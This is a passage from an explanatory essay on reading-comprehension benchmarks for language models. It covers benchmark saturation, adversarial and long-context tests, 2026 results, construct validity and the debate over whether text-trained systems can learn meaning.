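- Questions that require a written answer did no better than multiple choice. This comparison is stronger, with 31 benchmarks against 28.
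- Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but they were also newer, which explains most of the difference.
- Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but not reliably so once the researchers accounted for age.

Benchmarks written by experts held up better, according to Akhtar and colleagues, although differences in age complicate that comparison too.

Larger test sets were also less saturated, partly because the formula gives a benchmark with more questions a lower index for the same scores. Writing more questions is still sound advice, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

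### Why the last few points say little

On MATH-500, the best model solved 496 problems and the fifth best solved 491. Both attempted the same problems, so a fairer comparison uses only those that one solved and the other missed. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if there were five such problems and the best model solved all of them. But if two equally good models disagreed on five problems, one of them would solve all five 1 time in 16, so even this result would not meet the usual 1 in 20 threshold for statistical significance.

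A larger test reduces the effect of luck on scores but not the effect of wrong labels. Wrong labels limit the score a system can reach with correct answers, and it can pass that limit only by giving wrong answers that match the labels.

Researchers can get more information out of an old test by giving its questions different weights. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It estimates the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

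*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly, the question gives *a*²*p*(1 − *p*) of information about *θ*, which is greatest when that chance is even. A question the model answers correctly 98% of the time gives about a thirteenth as much. Hofmann and colleagues' program therefore picks each question to match its current estimate of the model's ability, as some computerised exams do for students. The program rarely picks questions with a low *a*, and the researchers found that many of these are mislabelled.

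They tested the method on six models saved at many points during pretraining, when scores should keep rising. With 50 questions per benchmark, the correlation between training time and score was 0.86, compared with 0.62 for another way of choosing 50 questions. But the method can only choose from existing questions. If a model can answer nearly all of them, none are at its level, and somebody has to write harder ones.

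### More reasoning per question

DROP, released in 2019, kept SQuAD's format of a paragraph and a question but required counting, sorting or arithmetic. In one example, a painting estimated at $12 million sold for $16.3 million, and the system must calculate the difference. The answer, $4.3 million, is not in the text, so the system cannot copy it. Crowdworkers wrote about 96,000 questions, which had to be ones that BiDAF, a 2016 model, could not answer.

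When DROP was released, the best systems scored about 33% F1, compared with 96% for experts. Researchers first closed much of this gap by adding parts to their models that could count and subtract, which did not necessarily make the models better at reading. General language models then caught up without such parts. GPT-4 scored 81% in 2023, and DeepSeek reported 92% for its R1 model in January 2025.

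### Many tasks in one score

A system that has adapted to patterns peculiar to one dataset gains less if that dataset is only a small part of its score. GLUE, released in April 2018, averages results over nine tasks, including inference, paraphrase and sentiment. In one task, built from SQuAD, systems must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Systems passed GLUE's human baseline in just over a year.

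SuperGLUE replaced GLUE in 2019. Its eight tasks, which include the yes/no reading test BoolQ, were chosen because they were easy for people but not for BERT. Models passed the human baseline in January 2021, about 20 months after the benchmark's release. Combining several tasks made it harder to raise the score with a trick that works on one dataset, but pretraining improved performance on nearly all the tasks at once.

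MMLU (2020) covers 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 44% on it, and three years later GPT-4 scored 86%. MMLU became a standard test for language models, but most of its questions come without a passage, so a model has to rely on what it learned in training. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model uses a text it has just received. The 60 benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' study include MMLU and five others derived from it, such as a harder version with more answer options and a version with corrected labels.

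### Questions written to defeat a current model

A fixed set of questions gets easier as models improve, so some researchers had people write questions that current models got wrong. For AdversarialQA (2020), crowdworkers wrote questions about SQuAD's paragraphs while a model tried to answer each one, and the team kept only the questions the model answered wrongly. They repeated this with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 12,000 questions for each model.

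*Dynabench* (2021) introduced a website where people write questions meant to fool a current model, with newer models replacing older ones over time. One of its examples is ANLI, an inference test written in several rounds. Its designers wanted a moving target "rather than a static benchmark that will eventually saturate". GPT-3 scored barely above chance on ANLI.

One objection to building a test from questions that a particular model gets wrong is that it measures that model's faults. Suppose that models A and B each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly and make their errors independently. If the test contains only questions that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, though neither is better overall. The test may also consist of odd questions that rarely come up, because it leaves out the ordinary ones that the model can answer.

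AdversarialQA's results partly answer this objection. One experiment tested whether further data would help RoBERTa with questions it got wrong after training on SQuAD. RoBERTa scored 39.9% F1 on them after training on questions written against BiDAF, and 41.0% after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself. If the BiDAF questions had exploited only BiDAF's own faults, they would have helped a very different model much less. But this experiment is about training, and it doesn't make the test fair to the model that the question writers were trying to beat.

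A second problem is that repeating the process may stop helping. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analysed an idealised version in which annotators find every case a model gets wrong and add it to the next round's data. They assumed that builders can always train a model with an error rate of at most *ε* on the current data.

The first model is wrong on at most a share *ε* of all cases. Half of the second round's data consists of these errors. Since the second model is wrong on at most a share *ε* of this data, it repeats at most a share 2*ε* of the first model's errors. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most *ε* × 2*ε*, or 2*ε*², of all cases. A third round works similarly. If the three models vote, the majority is wrong only where at least two of them are, so adding the bounds for the three pairs gives an error rate of at most 11*ε*². When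 *ε* is 1%, this is 0.11%.

Shirali and colleagues proved that further rounds can't guarantee a substantially lower error. For any number of rounds, there are tasks on which the error stays at around *ε*². As errors from more rounds accumulate in the data, each round's errors make up a smaller part of it, so a new model can get old cases wrong again and still stay within its error limit. Combining the results of several such sequences lowers the guaranteed error to around *ε*³ but would be much harder to organise.

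Wrong labels make matters worse, because a correct answer then looks like an error. Suppose 3% of labels are wrong and a model answers 98% of questions correctly. About 60% of its apparent errors will be on questions with wrong labels. Annotators add the questions the model appears to get wrong, so people have to check the labels again in every round.

The proof concerns the worst case, though progress also stalled after a few rounds in simulations on two datasets. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes an experiment with real crowdworkers, who wrote 550 inference items per round for 20 rounds. They fooled the model less often as it was updated, while a model that was not updated remained about as easy to fool. The researchers stopped at 20 rounds because scores on their validation sets were levelling off. Progress here seems to have continued well beyond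 three rounds before it slowed.

### Longer texts

SQuAD's passages are single paragraphs, so a system never needs information from 200 pages earlier. NarrativeQA, released in 2017, contains questions about whole books and film scripts. People wrote the questions from summaries, which kept the cost down and made the questions harder to answer by matching words in the full text. No model of the time could process a whole book at once, so systems had to search for promising passages first.

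QuALITY (2022) uses texts of about 5,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Its question writers read the whole text, and other people then tried to answer each question after skimming the text for 45 seconds. About half of the questions were too hard to answer this way, and these form a harder subset. The best model the benchmark's designers tested scored 55% on the whole test, and people scored 93.5%.

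By 2026 the leading models could take in up to a million tokens. Many evaluations test this ability by hiding one fact in a long text and asking for it, a task called "needle in a haystack". *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on long-text understanding, reports that leading models do this almost perfectly. However, it cites one benchmark on which accuracy falls sharply beyond 100,000 tokens when the text only implies the key information, and another on which models fail to combine evidence from different parts of a document. The needle task is much like answering a SQuAD question about a very long passage, and both became easy because a model only has to find one matching place.

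*SagaScale* (2026) uses complete novels, which average more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese. A program creates the questions and answers using outside sources such as Wikipedia. Most of the 12 models tested struggled with the full novels, and the exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's 2025 model. Giving a model the whole novel could work far better than having it retrieve passages.

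Because the questions draw on sources like Wikipedia, a model may have learned some of the answers without reading the novel. Testing the model on the questions alone would show how often this happens. The problem matters more for famous books than for paragraphs on topics such as precipitation.

### Reading tests in late 2026

Short-passage reading tests have largely disappeared from the results that companies and independent testers put first. OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with computer use, software, science and mathematics. The independent tester Artificial Analysis lists the nine tests in its overall index in *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. None uses short passages, and only one, AA-LCR, tests the reading of long texts. When Artificial Analysis introduced AA-LCR in 2025, it had 100 questions about sets of documents averaging about 100,000 tokens.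 With so few questions, a score of 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 8.5 points, so the test can't reliably separate models a few points apart.

A buyer therefore can't learn from these rankings how the newest models score on SQuAD or DROP. The closest recent evidence is from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, whose models correctly labelled 93% to 98% of newly written inference items that lacked the usual give-away words. This suggests that models have little room left to improve on short, clearly worded texts.

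Very long inputs still separate strong models. The website Agentpedia gives results from Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. One of the tests, GraphWalks, gives the model a long list of connections between points in a network. In its BFS task, the model has to find all the points a given number of steps from a starting point.

| Model | F1 at 256,000 tokens | F1 at 1 million tokens |
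|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 91.1% | 79.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 85.9% | 68.1% |

The gap between the models more than doubled, from 5 points to 11, when the input was four times as long. On an easier task, finding only the points that lead directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5% at a million tokens, so a test can be close to its ceiling even at this length. GraphWalks contains no prose. It measures whether a model can keep track of many connections in a long input, which a reader of a novel also has to do, but not whether the model understands why a character acts.

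Long-text scores also tend to rise with scores on other tests. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed Artificial Analysis's July 2026 results on twelve benchmarks, including one for retrieval from long texts. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79.

### How long benchmarks last

SQuAD's exact match baseline lasted about 19 months, from June 2016 to January 2018. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, reached its ceiling sooner. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that people could solve every environment and that leading models scored under 1%. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, and in November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%.

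Both results came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the foundation's standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as the news site EconoTimes reported in October 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup in the same month. ARC-AGI-3 therefore still separates the best models on the standard setup, even though scores on the adapted setup have reached the ceiling.

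The two lifetimes also end at different points, because systems could still improve a lot after passing SQuAD's baseline but cannot improve on a score of 100%. Applying one definition of saturation to many benchmarks gives a fairer comparison. In the figures that Ulurmak and Kurban quote from the study of 60 benchmarks, 54.5% of those more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. If the youngest group is typical, there is a substantial chance that a new benchmark will no longer distinguish between the best models within two years.

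## What a score can show about understanding

Psychologists can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they have to argue that a person's answers on a test reflect the trait. Benchmark designers are in the same position with reading comprehension, and several groups have borrowed the psychologists' methods. These methods can show whether a score behaves as a measure of reading should, but they can't settle what "understanding" means, which is a large part of the dispute over language models.

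### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait it is said to measure. The term comes from a committee of American psychologists who worked on test standards in the early 1950s. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained it with an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam.

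If the tester only wants to predict sweaty palms, the correlation is enough. But if the tester concludes that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since failure upsets ambitious students too. The tester then needs other evidence. In the example, scores on X also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are (0.45) and with scores on an established anxiety scale (0.68), as expected if X measures anxiety. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, which is evidence against the ambition explanation. Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to estimate how far a test reflects the trait instead of declaring it valid.

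If coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their schoolwork, the test can still be a good measure of how well they think, but it is a poor measure if only the scores rise. Fine-tuning on SQuAD is a form of coaching. Models fine-tuned on one question set did poorly on others, so part of the improvement was only in the scores.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) divides evidence for a test's validity into two kinds. Convergent evidence shows that different tests of the same ability correlate. Discriminant evidence shows that a test correlates less with tests of other abilities, so a test can fail because those correlations are too high.

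In a 1930s test of social intelligence, the section on sense of humour correlated at only about 0.3 with the sections on remembering faces and recognising moods, but at 0.48 with the comprehension section of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The social sections had no more in common with each other than with those of the ordinary test, so there was little reason to believe in a separate social intelligence.

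Two tests can also agree because they share a format. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring several traits, each by several methods. On two question sets, newer language models beat older ones only when researchers presented the questions as multiple choice, so the advantage came from the format.

### What 445 benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how often benchmark designers provide such evidence. The review started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model cut these to 522. A team of 29 specialists then rejected 77 and answered 21 questions about each of the remaining 445.

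| What the paper does | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Defines the ability or behaviour it tests | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with others like it | 35.2% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the papers define what they test in a way most researchers would accept.

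One main reviewer judged each paper. When a second reviewer read 46 of them, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Differences of a few points in the table mean little, then, but 16% is low even allowing for this disagreement. The search terms also left out most older work, including SQuAD.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations based on their findings. Designers should define the ability they are testing, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative questions, and explain what they take from older datasets. They should also plan for contamination, use statistics, study the errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid.

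GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, shows why the second recommendation matters for reading. Its designers say its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a model can fail a problem by misreading it. Bean and colleagues suggest measuring how much each skill contributes. Cronbach and Meehl had given nearly the same example, of students who do badly on a mathematics test because they misread the questions.

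### Looking for a reading ability in the scores

With scores from many models on many tests, researchers can look for convergent and discriminant evidence statistically. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains the usual method, factor analysis, with the equation

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is a model's scores on the tests, *f* its unobserved abilities, *L* the strength with which each ability affects each test, and *e* error. Suppose two tests have nothing in common except one ability, which affects them with strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 on a standard scale. Their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Factor analysis infers the abilities from such correlations.

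Kearns describes two earlier studies relevant to reading. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, including one they called "comprehension". This factor affected scores on Natural Questions, but also on tests of factual knowledge and common sense, and it rose steeply with the number of weights in a model. Ilić and Gignac looked for a separate reading and writing ability in 591 models, but could not distinguish it from specialist knowledge. A general factor explained about 66% of the variation in scores.

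A general factor can appear simply because large models do better at everything. If two tests correlate at 0.64 with each other and at 0.55 with model size, the correlation that remains after removing the effect of size is

(0.64 − 0.55²) / (1 − 0.55²) = 0.48

Kearns found a drop of this size in real data, from 0.64 to 0.48 on average, in the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. When Kearns included model size and allowed for a curved relationship between ability and score, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

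Kearns also tested whether these factors predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.64). The thesis therefore offers a way to measure validity, but only weak evidence that it works better than the alternatives. None of its 19 tasks is a passage-reading test like SQuAD.

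In 2026, Zhu tested whether four benchmarks of professional work measure anything separate from general ability, using 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. The four did not form a factor of their own after Zhu removed the effect of release date. However, three factors predicted the score on a left-out benchmark better than one factor did, at least with the simpler prediction methods. This result also held for the other eight benchmarks, so it suggests that the scores reflect more than one ability but does not show that professional work is one of them.

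Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity either, although the term is widely used. So far, results from tests that involve reading tend to agree with one another, but they also agree with results from many other tests. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model is generally capable than that it has a distinct ability to read.

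### Can a system learn meaning from text alone?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however high it scores on benchmarks. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what speakers want to communicate with them. On this definition, understanding an expression means recovering the speaker's intent. They conclude that text alone doesn't contain enough information to learn the relation, because people mostly talk about things outside language.

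Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how one of them will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in that person's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then the other islander, A, sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it has seen "Cool idea, great job!" follow similar messages, so it sends that. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller argue that its earlier replies worked because A had supplied their meaning.

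They say their argument does not apply to systems trained on reading comprehension data, such as a fine-tuned BERT. The labels in that data specify how pieces of text relate in meaning, and a good enough network might learn some aspects of meaning from them. They still distrust SQuAD scores, partly because crowdworkers wrote questions that nobody really wanted to ask.

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that, on this account, systems that handle only form lack understanding by definition. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the proof convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and its sense, which is the way it presents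 that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. If meaning includes sense, a model's representations could carry some meaning.

The octopus story is most persuasive if a word can be about coconuts only through some causal or informational link to coconuts, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out. Another reply is that words might be about things because the relations among words match the relations among things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that word vectors from language models can be mapped onto vectors from image models precisely enough to retrieve the right visual concept from text. If researchers fit the map with matched words and pictures, those pairs supply part of the missing link between words and things. But the map would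 work on new words only if the language model had already learned from text to arrange them much as the image model does.

A third reply is that text contains clues to meaning. Bender and Koller say that a model trained on Java programs without ever seeing one run could not learn what the programs do. Critics answered that programmers also write tests stating what the result should be. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues studied how much a learner could get from such statements if it could ask whether any two expressions are equal.

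In a language where every expression has one fixed value, like arithmetic, a learner that can check whether two expressions are equal can give equal expressions the same representation. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first string equal to the given expression, and represents the expression by that string's position. "2+6" and "8" get the same position, so the learner treats them as equal without anyone showing it eight objects.

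The method can fail when a name has different values in different places, as variables do in programs and pronouns do in English. Merrill and colleagues construct languages with a hidden number *M*, which may be infinite, where the learner can only check whether particular numbers are smaller than *M*. No finite set of checks can distinguish an infinite *M* from one larger than every number tried. A person limited to the same checks could not distinguish them either, so the limit comes from this kind of evidence rather than from the learner being a machine. The result also concerns perfect knowledge of a language, which no reading test requires. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about English, though they expect it to be harder than code.

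The octopus story also implies that a system trained only on text will eventually fail in a new situation. GPT-2, a 2019 model, answered the request about the bear with "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots usually give sensible advice, but developers now also train models on images and on people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller count both as information beyond form, so the success of these models can't refute a claim about text alone. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) holds that a language model could in principle master language much as people do. Better chatbots make that easier to believe, but they don't prove it.

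A reading score can't settle this debate, because the two sides define understanding differently. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean only open assault and one who also includes hidden hostility. Evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness may persuade the first that it does not. Similarly, someone who thinks understanding requires a link to real coconuts will not accept a score for answering questions about a paragraph on coconuts as evidence of it. The two sides can still agree on a narrower claim, such as that a system reliably reports what a passage states and implies.

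### Four views of what a reading test should contain

In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue that benchmark designers rarely start by deciding what a system should learn from a passage. They compare the search for ever harder questions to a sprinter training by copying whatever exercises in the gym look hard. Question writers also leave out what seems obvious to people, even though a machine may not know it.

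They propose a list of contents for stories, drawn from research on what human readers attend to:

- where people and things are at each point;
- what happens, and in what order;
- how events physically cause other events;
- how beliefs, wishes and feelings lead to actions.

In their example, a dog called Rover runs out of the door, barks when he feels the rain, and runs back in. A reader should know that Rover was in the yard between the two runs and that it is still raining at the end. A reader should also be able to explain that Rover went in because rain falls on things outside, going in would keep him dry, and dogs usually prefer to be dry. Span questions could cover few of these points, since most are not stated in the text.

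This gives designers a defined body of content from which to choose questions, which SQuAD lacks. Cronbach and Meehl call a test's match with such a body of content its content validity. But the list covers only stories, and Dunietz and colleagues call it a minimum because it leaves out, for example, a story's message. The answers are also long explanations, which are hard to score. Their pilot experiment suggested that the models of 2020 did not understand stories in this sense, but it is not evidence about current models.

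Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that no dataset can stand for general ability, because every dataset covers particular tasks in a particular setting. Results on reading tests support their argument, since in 2019 the best systems scored about 95% on SQuAD but about 33% on DROP's counting and arithmetic questions. Yet scores on Zhu's twelve benchmarks tend to rise together, so a score on one helps predict the others. A benchmark can therefore be a useful indicator of general ability among similar models, even if it doesn't cover everything that ability involves. It may stop being a useful indicator when developers start training specifically for it.

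In 2021, Samuel Bowman and George Dahl argued for repairing benchmarks rather than abandoning them. They say a good score should imply good performance on the task, labels should be accurate and unambiguous, tests should be large enough to detect real differences, and benchmarks should not reward systems with harmful social biases. They doubt that collecting questions that fool a current model solves these problems.

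A benchmark needs about 6,700 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a system with 95% accuracy and one with 96%, at the usual significance threshold and assuming the two systems make their errors independently. SQuAD's test set is large enough, but many newer ones are far too small. Adding questions doesn't make a benchmark more valid, though, since a million questions that a system can answer by matching words would still measure word matching.

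On a behavioural view, understanding is just success on enough varied tasks. Merrill and colleagues trace this approach to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to credit a machine with thinking if a judge couldn't tell it from a person in a written conversation. Wendy Lehnert argued in a similar spirit for testing machines with questions. The philosopher John Searle objected to the behavioural view in 1980 with a thought experiment about a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. From outside, the system seems to understand Chinese, but Searle holds that neither the person nor anything else in the room does.

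The behavioural view is stronger than it may look, because a system can't answer enough new questions from memory alone. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words, so a system that handles freshly written questions must use some general procedure. But that procedure may be a shortcut. SQuAD models seemed for a while to succeed on varied questions, until adding one misleading sentence to a passage showed that many were matching words. Anyone who holds the behavioural view therefore needs to test systems on altered texts and new sources, just as someone who rejects it would, and has to say how much variety is enough.

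### Eight checks on a reported gain

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a four-step procedure from educational testing. Researchers state what they want to infer from a score, list the conditions that would make the inference valid, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. Researchers can check these conditions for a reading benchmark as follows.

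| Check | What a pass supports | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim, including the task and kind of text | Others can test the claim | The score shows only a better result on one test set |
| Check the scoring and the size of the difference | One system does better by this scoring rule on questions of this kind | The gain may be chance or a matter of how answers are worded |
| Remove the question or the passage | A shortcut that uses only the remaining part is unlikely to explain the score | Some of the score may not require reading |
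| Alter the text | The system responds correctly to the details that changed | The claim can't extend to texts with such changes |
| Change the source of the text | The claim extends to the new source | The claim stays with the old source |
| Check for leaked questions | Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation | Only new questions can show how large the gain is |
| Test people under equal conditions | A comparison with people on these texts is fair | The gain over older systems stands, but any claim to match people does not |
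| Look for the gain on other tests of reading | The claim extends beyond one format | The system may have improved only at this format |

The best program on SQuAD scored 51% F1 in 2016, and XLNet scored 95.1% in 2019. This rise could show that programs got better at picking out the answer to a factual question from a short passage. A broader claim is that they got better at reading, and newspapers claimed that they read better than people.

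A rise of 44 points on 9,533 questions can't be chance, but what improved is less obvious. The 2016 program chose a phrase from the right sentence 79.3% of the time. If it had always found the right sentence but chosen words within it no better than before, it would have scored about 64% (51.0 / 0.793, assuming no credit for phrases from wrong sentences). The remaining 31 points of the rise must have come from better choices within the sentence. Some of these choices required telling "gravity" from "atmospheric water vapor", while others only required learning how many words the workers tended to highlight.

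SQuAD passed the input-removal check in 2018, when models did very badly with only the question or only the passage. But those models predated BERT. A pretrained model may answer some questions correctly without the passage, so researchers have to repeat the check for each new kind of model.

The 2017 models clearly failed when Jia and Liang added misleading sentences, but ordinary Wikipedia edits hardly affected later fine-tuned models. The narrow claim therefore holds for ordinary text but not for text written to mislead the system.

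The best evidence that rising SQuAD scores reflected a real improvement comes from testing models on text from a different source. Models that did better on SQuAD also did better on questions about Amazon reviews.

SQuAD's secret test set makes leaked answers an unlikely explanation for the rise in scores up to 2019. But BERT and XLNet had trained on Wikipedia and may have seen the passages. New questions on other Wikipedia articles can't rule out an advantage from this, so the Amazon results are more useful because their text comes from outside Wikipedia. A secret test set is no longer enough for current language models, because SQuAD's training and development questions have been public for years, so evaluators need newly written questions on recent text.

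The newspapers' claim fails the comparison with people, since practised readers matched XLNet on SQuAD and clearly beat it on Amazon reviews.

Results on other reading tests are mixed. Scores on RACE's multiple-choice exams rose from 44% in 2017 to about 65% in 2019, so the gain was not limited to highlighting phrases. On DROP, most of the gain disappeared. Pretraining also raised scores in parsing and on most of the tasks in GLUE, so the rise was not specific to reading. The evidence supports the claim that programs got much better at finding stated facts in short passages from several sources, probably as part of a wider improvement in processing language. It doesn't show that they had learned to follow an argument or explain a character's motives, because SQuAD hardly tested either.
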